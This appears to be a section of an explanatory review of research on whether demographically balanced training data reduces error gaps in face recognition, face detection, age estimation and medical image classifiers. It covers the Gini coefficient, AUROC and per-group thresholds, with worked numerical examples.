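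### Balanced and unbalanced training in 2026

Linghu and colleagues also trained the smaller network on BUPT-Globalface, a larger dataset with unequal ethnic shares. They tested the networks on Racial Faces in the Wild and on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has equal groups for both gender and ethnicity. To measure inequality, they used the Gini coefficient. For *D* groups with error rates *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a mean error rate *ē*, it is

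*G* = *D*/(*D* − 1) × (sum of |*e*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>j</sub>| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*D*²*ē*)

It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors.

| Training data and test | True match rate | Inequality of false matches | Inequality of false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancedface, tested on Racial Faces in the Wild | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Globalface, tested on Racial Faces in the Wild | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
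| Balancedface, tested on BFW | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Globalface, tested on BFW | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

The unbalanced data gave more equal false non-match rates on both tests, but much less equal false match rates on BFW. The comparison does not isolate the effect of balance, because Globalface is also larger, but it shows that a dataset can look fairer on one kind of error and less fair on the other.

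The false match scores on Racial Faces in the Wild are also very imprecise. Across the methods that Linghu and colleagues tested, the scores change in steps of about 0.06, which implies only about 11 false matches in the four groups combined. If the groups had 7, 2, 2 and 0 false matches, the coefficient would be 0.64. Moving one false match from the first group to the last would reduce it to 0.45.

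Linghu and colleagues argue that balancing can improve a group's average scores, but that false matches come from the rare pairs of different people with unusually high scores. Their method, DeSCon, targets those pairs. Its "Hard" version compares each training photograph with the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same ethnic group in the batch, and adds a loss that pushes the photograph's template away from those ten. It also pulls together the templates of photographs of the same person.

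On BFW, this method reduced the inequality of false matches from 0.64 to 0.34 for the larger network trained on balanced data, and raised its true match rate from 78.0% to 79.9%. For the smaller network, the inequality barely changed (0.44 to 0.42). With the unbalanced data, it fell from 0.82 to 0.66. The method needs ethnicity labels during training but not afterwards. These results suggest that changing the training method can help where balanced data falls short, although the benefit varied considerably.

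Karpukhin and colleagues also used BFW to test a network trained on their balanced synthetic faces. Its disparity in accuracy between groups was 0.043, compared with 0.068 and 0.087 for networks trained on two other synthetic datasets. As in their other tests, its overall accuracy on standard benchmarks was lower.

### Leaving out one group at a time

Removing a group entirely should have a stronger effect than changing its share. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) tried this in *WIDER-FAIR*, for face detection rather than recognition. One person labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images from WIDER-FACE, a standard detection dataset. About 71% of the ethnicity labels were White.

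The researchers trained versions of the YOLOv5 detector that each left out one group, keeping the number of training images constant. They tested every version on the same images, chosen so that each group's pictures were similarly difficult, and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives the share of faces the detector found.

| Group left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
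|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not reduce detection of those faces compared with the other two versions. Leaving out Black faces reduced their detection by two to three points. But even when the training data included Black faces, the detector found them less often than faces from any other group, so their absence explains only part of the gap. White faces, the most common in training, were not the easiest to detect.

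With both sexes in the training data, the detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. Leaving out men lowered men's rate to 71.1% and raised women's to 78.8%. Leaving out women lowered women's rate to 74.5% and left men's almost unchanged at 73.1%, which halved the disparity. As with some of the recognition results, the disparity shrank because the detector became worse on the group it had handled better, in this case women.

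Detection is easier than recognition in one respect, because faces from all groups share the same basic layout. A detector may therefore find faces from a group it was not trained on, while a recognition network has to learn the details that distinguish people within that group. The results may also reflect one annotator's mistakes.

### Age estimation

*Ethnic Representation Matters* (2024) tested balancing on software that estimates a person's age. It used two datasets, UTKFace and APPA-REAL, and adapted a network already trained on ImageNet. APPA-REAL had 6,686 images of White people, 674 of Asian people and 231 of Black people.

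The researchers first repeated images of the Black and Asian groups until all three groups were the same size. They then removed between 10% and 100% of one group's images at a time. For each mix, they calculated every group's average error in years and the standard deviation of the three averages (labelled "spread" in the table).

| Training mix | Spread, APPA-REAL | Spread, UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
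| Original | 0.19 years | 0.74 years |
| Equal, by repeating images | 0.21 years | 0.85 years |
| Mix with the smallest spread | 0.04 years | 0.30 years |
| White group removed | 0.94 years | 1.36 years |

Giving each ethnic group an equal share of the images slightly increased the spread in error between groups in both datasets. The spread was smallest when 20% of the White group's images were then removed from APPA-REAL and 90% of the Asian group's from UTKFace. Both of these reduced sets made age estimates less accurate overall than the original data did, raising the average error from 6.45 to 7.16 years on APPA-REAL and from 4.89 to 5.48 years on UTKFace.

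In UTKFace, the network's age estimates were off by about three years for Asian people and five for the other two groups. Removing most of the Asian images narrowed the gap mainly by making estimates for Asian people worse, so the narrower gap is a poor reason to discard those images.

The smallest spreads may also be partly due to luck, because the researchers picked those mixes from 32 per dataset. The results for APPA-REAL's Black group were particularly erratic. Its error was 12.8% above the original when the researchers removed 10% of its images and 22.1% above when they removed 20%, but it was often lower when they removed more. Having so few photographs to repeat probably limited what the equal mix could achieve.

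The experiment balanced ethnic groups but not ages, so it does not show whether adding photographs of older people would make age estimates for them more accurate.

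## What balanced training data does to accuracy on medical images

Balancing training data has had mixed effects on accuracy for medical images, as it has for faces. In chest X-rays, adding images of the underrepresented sex has raised accuracy for that sex, but some accuracy gaps have persisted with balanced data. A dataset with equal shares can also misrepresent the patients a hospital treats, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others.

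### How patient data become skewed

Most medical datasets come from hospital records, which leave out people who cannot afford care, live far away or never get a referral. *Machine learning for medical imaging* also points out that patients referred to hospital have the disease in question more often than volunteers in a population study.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes 257,322 patients whose tissue samples the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had digitised. The table compares the patients whose race was known with the city's residents.

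| Group | Patients | City residents |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43.7% | 30.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 22.8% | 28.7% |
| Black | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Asian | 8.9% | 15.1% |

The hospital and census categories differ slightly, and the race of 19% of the patients was unknown. Unequal access to care may explain part of the difference. Age may also contribute, if the groups differ in age and older people have more biopsies. Women made up 62.4% of the patients, probably in part because of which organs doctors sample. The collection has 75,781 breast specimens and 58,135 prostate specimens, as well as samples from the cervix, uterus and placenta.

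Some patients also have far more images than others. In ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, one patient has 184 X-rays and many have only one. A model trained on all the images therefore learns disproportionately from people who were ill for a long time.

A skin lesion usually enters a dataset because somebody thought it worth photographing, and some datasets include only lesions that a doctor cut out and tested. This selection changes how common cancer appears. About 20% of the lesions in a cleaned version of the ISIC archive, a large public collection, are malignant. In PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone pictures from Brazil, the share is 71% among lesions with a biopsy result. Darker skin is also underrepresented in two dermatology datasets that record skin type. Types V and VI, the two darkest, appear in 13.8% of their test images, but roughly 25% to 40% of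 the world's population has these skin types.

Differences in disease frequency between groups skew a dataset even when a hospital includes every patient. The European Society of Radiology's *Does gender bias exist in radiology AI?* describes a study of myeloma, a blood cancer, that enrols consecutive patients. If more men than women have the disease, the dataset will contain more men. Frequency can also vary with age. Among the biopsied lesions in PAD-UFES-20, 64% were malignant in people aged 50 or under and 73% in people over 80.

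### When equal shares conflict with the patient mix

The choice of target distribution matters more when the groups differ in size and disease frequency. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are over 60. A model trained on the clinic's own age mix misdiagnoses 10% of the older patients and 16% of the younger ones, while a model trained on equal shares misdiagnoses 11% and 13%. Training on equal shares cuts the gap from six percentage points to two but raises the overall error from 11.2% to 11.4%, or two more mistakes per 1,000 patients.

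Balancing the diagnoses within each group causes a different problem. Suppose 5% of photographed lesions are malignant in younger patients and 30% in older ones, but a developer makes both groups half malignant for training. The model then sees a lesion of a kind that is four times as common among cancers as among harmless lesions. It estimates the risk of cancer at 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% for everybody. The real risks are much lower:

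- younger patients: (0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) = 17%
- older patients: (0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70) = 63%

The developer can correct the estimates afterwards, but only by finding out how common the disease is in each group at each clinic.

Leaving the real frequencies in the data lets the model use group membership as a clue to disease, even if the patient's group is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained models to identify patients' sex, age group and race from tissue slides, with average AUROCs of 0.828, 0.733 and 0.662. When each group appeared equally often in training, these scores fell by at most 0.018. Balancing the groups therefore leaves the visual signs that distinguish them, though these results do not establish that diagnostic models use those signs.

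### An early test on chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on balance in medical images, published as *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in ChestX-ray14, where 56.5% of the images show men, and varied women's share of the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Each split of the data had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of cases of each disease for men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

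Networks trained on images of only one gender did worse on the other. Even when the scarcer gender supplied 25% of the images, average AUROC for that gender was significantly lower than with equal shares. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital.

When tested on women, networks trained on equal shares of women and men did not differ significantly in accuracy from networks trained only on women, and the same was true for men. Replacing half of the images of women with images of men therefore did not detectably reduce accuracy for women, which suggests that much of what a network learns from one gender carries over to the other.

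A later comparison of three public datasets fits this result. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports higher performance on men in all three, and smaller gaps in the two with more equal numbers of men and women. Performance was also worse on patients under 40 and over 64, who were scarcer. But the datasets differ in many ways besides their demographic mix, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

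### Gaps that remained after balancing

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one X-ray per patient. They trained a separate network for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. For most diseases, the networks did not do better on the gender they had seen more often, which suggests that the number of images is not the only cause of the gaps.

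The clearest example was pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. In the NIH data, networks did better on men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women regardless of the ratio of men to women in the training data. A consistent biological difference between men and women should have produced a gap in the same direction in both datasets.

One proposed explanation for the gap was that breast tissue obscures the lungs. The researchers cropped out the lower two fifths of every X-ray, but the gap remained. They then trained networks on one dataset and tested them on images from the other. The gap was large only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the test images or their labels.

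Label errors may be part of the cause. Software extracted the diagnoses from written reports, and it could misread "no change from previous" as a sign that the patient was healthy. When the researchers chose an X-ray with a recorded disease for each patient who had one, instead of a random X-ray, AUROC rose considerably, most of all in the NIH data. This suggests that many images labelled healthy showed disease. Changing the shares of men and women would not correct these labels.

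### Predicting when balance will help

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict whether changing a group's share of the training data will affect accuracy. If a network extracts similar features from images of sick people in two groups, and likewise for healthy people, then training it on images of either group has much the same effect.

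The researchers measure the difference with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of features. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. Suppose the distance is at most *ε* among people with the disease and among people without it. If two classifiers use the same features but learned from different group mixes, their accuracies on a group satisfy

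|difference in group accuracy| ≤ 2*ε* + |difference in overall accuracy|

With *ε* = 0.02 and overall accuracies one percentage point apart, accuracy on a group can change by at most five points. The bound is not very informative when *ε* is large, but in experiments, groups with more distinct features tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data.

Retraining the last layer of a chest X-ray network with 11 different age mixes made almost no difference to its accuracy. With skin images, however, accuracy on pictures from one source fell by almost 10% when the retraining data included none of them. Two large X-ray models, each already trained on over a million images, were also adapted with balanced data. Balancing by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by the type of X-ray or the angle of the picture raised average group accuracy by two to three points.

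Larrazabal and colleagues trained whole networks, whereas Alloula and colleagues mostly adjusted the last layer of a network that had already seen all the groups. This difference may explain why their results look inconsistent. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, the effects of the demographic mix on the loss were up to ten times as large. They also caution that broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" can hide differences between smaller groups.

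### Skin-lesion datasets with a controlled mix

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both sex and age. The researchers started with 71,035 images from the ISIC archive and had 35,884 lesions left after removing duplicates, images without an age and repeated pictures of the same patient.

Balancing by sex alone could have changed the ages or diagnoses of the patients as well. To prevent this, the researchers used linear programming, a method for finding the largest total that satisfies a set of linear equations and limits. The unknowns were the numbers of images in categories such as "harmless lesions of women over 60". For a dataset with 25% women, the main requirements were:

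- three times as many malignant lesions from men as from women
- equal numbers of malignant and harmless lesions
- equal numbers of patients above and below 60 for each sex
- no more images in any category than the archive contained

The largest solution had 2,206 malignant lesions from men and 735 from women. The researchers made seven such datasets, with 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% women, and cut them all to the size of the smallest, about 4,400 images. Controlling three attributes at once in this way left each dataset with only about 12% of the available lesions.

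The researchers trained three types of model on each dataset, five times each. The base model predicted only whether a lesion was malignant. The "reinforcing" model also learned to predict the patient's sex. The adversarial model was penalized when its internal features revealed the patient's sex. The test set had equal numbers of men and women.

### Results for men and women

Overall AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85, with little difference between the three model types. All three did better on men when women made up 25% of the training data or less. The base model did better on women only when it had trained on women alone.

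In Raumanns and colleagues' experiments, models did better on men when men were the majority of the training data, but did not do better on women when women were the majority. The base and reinforcing models did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the data. The adversarial model still did better on men at 75% women but not at 95%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that models trained on both sexes tended to favour men whatever the share of women.

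The researchers did not run significance tests because they had only five runs of each model. An earlier version of the study, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), included these tests but covered only five of the seven mixes. It found no significant gap between men and women when the training data was 50% or 75% women, except that the adversarial model did better on men at 75%.

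The reinforcing model could not learn to recognise a sex that was rare in its training data. When that data was 95% male, the model confidently labelled almost every woman in the test set as a man. It told the sexes apart best when trained on equal shares of men and women, but even then its AUROC for sex was only 0.73.

Dataset size may matter as well. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study of a commercial skin-cancer system whose training data were mostly male but contained over 150,000 images. That system showed no significant difference between the sexes.

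### Results for age

For the age experiment, the researchers built three datasets with equal numbers of men and women and of malignant and harmless lesions.

| Age | Younger mix | Balanced mix | Older mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 51–60 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 61–70 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 71–80 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 81 or over | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Training images | 4,740 | 4,120 | 2,348 |

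All three types of model did best on people aged 50 or under, even when they made up only 5% of the training images, and accuracy generally fell with age. Compared with the younger mix, the balanced mix improved the base and reinforcing models for people aged 71 to 80. The older mix narrowed the gaps between age groups further, partly because accuracy on the youngest group fell slightly. The older mix had only half as many images as the younger mix, which may have hidden some of the benefit of adding images of older people.

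The researchers suggest that wrinkles, pigment changes and visible blood vessels make lesions harder to judge on older skin. The test may also have been easier for the youngest group, which spans 50 years. Its malignant lesions came mostly from people near the upper end of that range, while its harmless ones came from people across the range, so a model could score well partly by recognising older skin.

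### Tests on other skin datasets

The researchers also tested their models, without further training, on PAD-UFES-20 and on DERM7PT, a set of 1,011 lesions from Italy. The ISIC and DERM7PT images were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface. Accuracy was considerably lower on both outside datasets, and lowest on the smartphone pictures in PAD-UFES-20.

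The differences between men and women were smaller on DERM7PT than on the ISIC images. On both outside datasets, DERM7PT and PAD-UFES-20, adversarial models trained mostly on women did better on women than on men, unlike in the ISIC test. The youngest group still had the best results on PAD-UFES-20, the only one of the two that records age. A training mix that equalises accuracy at one clinic may therefore fail to do so at another with different cameras and patients.

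Training on equal numbers of men and women can also leave a gap in the opposite direction. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* describes a network that was markedly better at detecting the disease in women, although Raumanns and colleagues report that it was trained on equal numbers of both.

### How one threshold creates a gap

As with match thresholds in face recognition, one shared threshold can produce different error rates in different groups, even if their AUROC is the same.

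Suppose a model scores ten people in each of two groups, and every score in group B is 10 points lower than the corresponding score in group A.

| | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 65 |
| Group B | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 55 |

Each group has 25 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The sick person has the higher score in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. With a shared threshold of 60, the model finds four of the five sick people in group A and wrongly flags one healthy person. In group B, it finds three of the five and flags no healthy people. Lowering group B's threshold to 50 would make both error rates the same as in group A.

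### Race-balanced pretraining

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real gaps follow this pattern. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models, combining nine existing image networks with classifiers for 13 findings. Each model had one threshold, chosen to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

In patients from two US hospitals, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups within either hospital. False positive rates did differ significantly, in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. ("Healthy" here means without the finding in question.)

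Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed cases. For example, among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically flagged 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and detected 50% of the positive ones. For White patients, the figures were 28% and 70%.

An AUROC gap can exist without being statistically significant. At the first hospital, the median gap was 0.060, but a typical test could detect only gaps above about 0.082. Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a misleading gap, because all the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other. When the researchers pooled all patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant AUROC gap between race groups.

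To test balancing, the researchers trained further networks on either 180,300 X-rays with the hospital's natural mix or 27,880 X-rays divided equally among five race categories. They made 78 comparisons between the two versions, covering three training methods, two network sizes and 13 findings. The gap in false positive rates changed significantly in 15 comparisons, increasing in seven and decreasing in eight. Within hospitals, the median gap was 0.089 with the natural mix and 0.096 with the balanced one. An untrained network with random parameters had a similar gap of 0.093.

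Balanced pretraining therefore did not reliably narrow the gap, although the balanced set was also much smaller. Balancing at a later stage could still help, because the researchers changed only the data for the image network and trained the final classifier on the same unbalanced X-rays in both versions.

### What separate thresholds would cost

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test separate thresholds. Suppose group B in the small example has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Lowering the group's threshold from 60 to 50 would increase the number of cases found from 60 to 80. It would also flag 180 of the 900 healthy patients instead of none, or nine false alarms for each extra case found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the follow-up tests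 are.

Even if both groups had the same error rates, a positive result would not be equally likely to be correct in each. In group B, 80 of the 260 positive results would be correct, or 31%. If 30% of group A had the disease, 63% of its positive results would be correct.

A hospital would also have to know each patient's group, and records are often incomplete, as at Mount Sinai. Thresholds for small groups are imprecise. With only 50 sick patients from a group, an estimated detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Separate thresholds for different X-ray views don't require hospitals to record race, and Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which such thresholds reduced a gap in missed diagnoses between race groups.

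Changing a model's threshold cannot improve how well it ranks patients. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. For the age group with the lowest AUROC in those models, adjusting the threshold could reduce missed cases but would add false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both would require a better model or clearer images.
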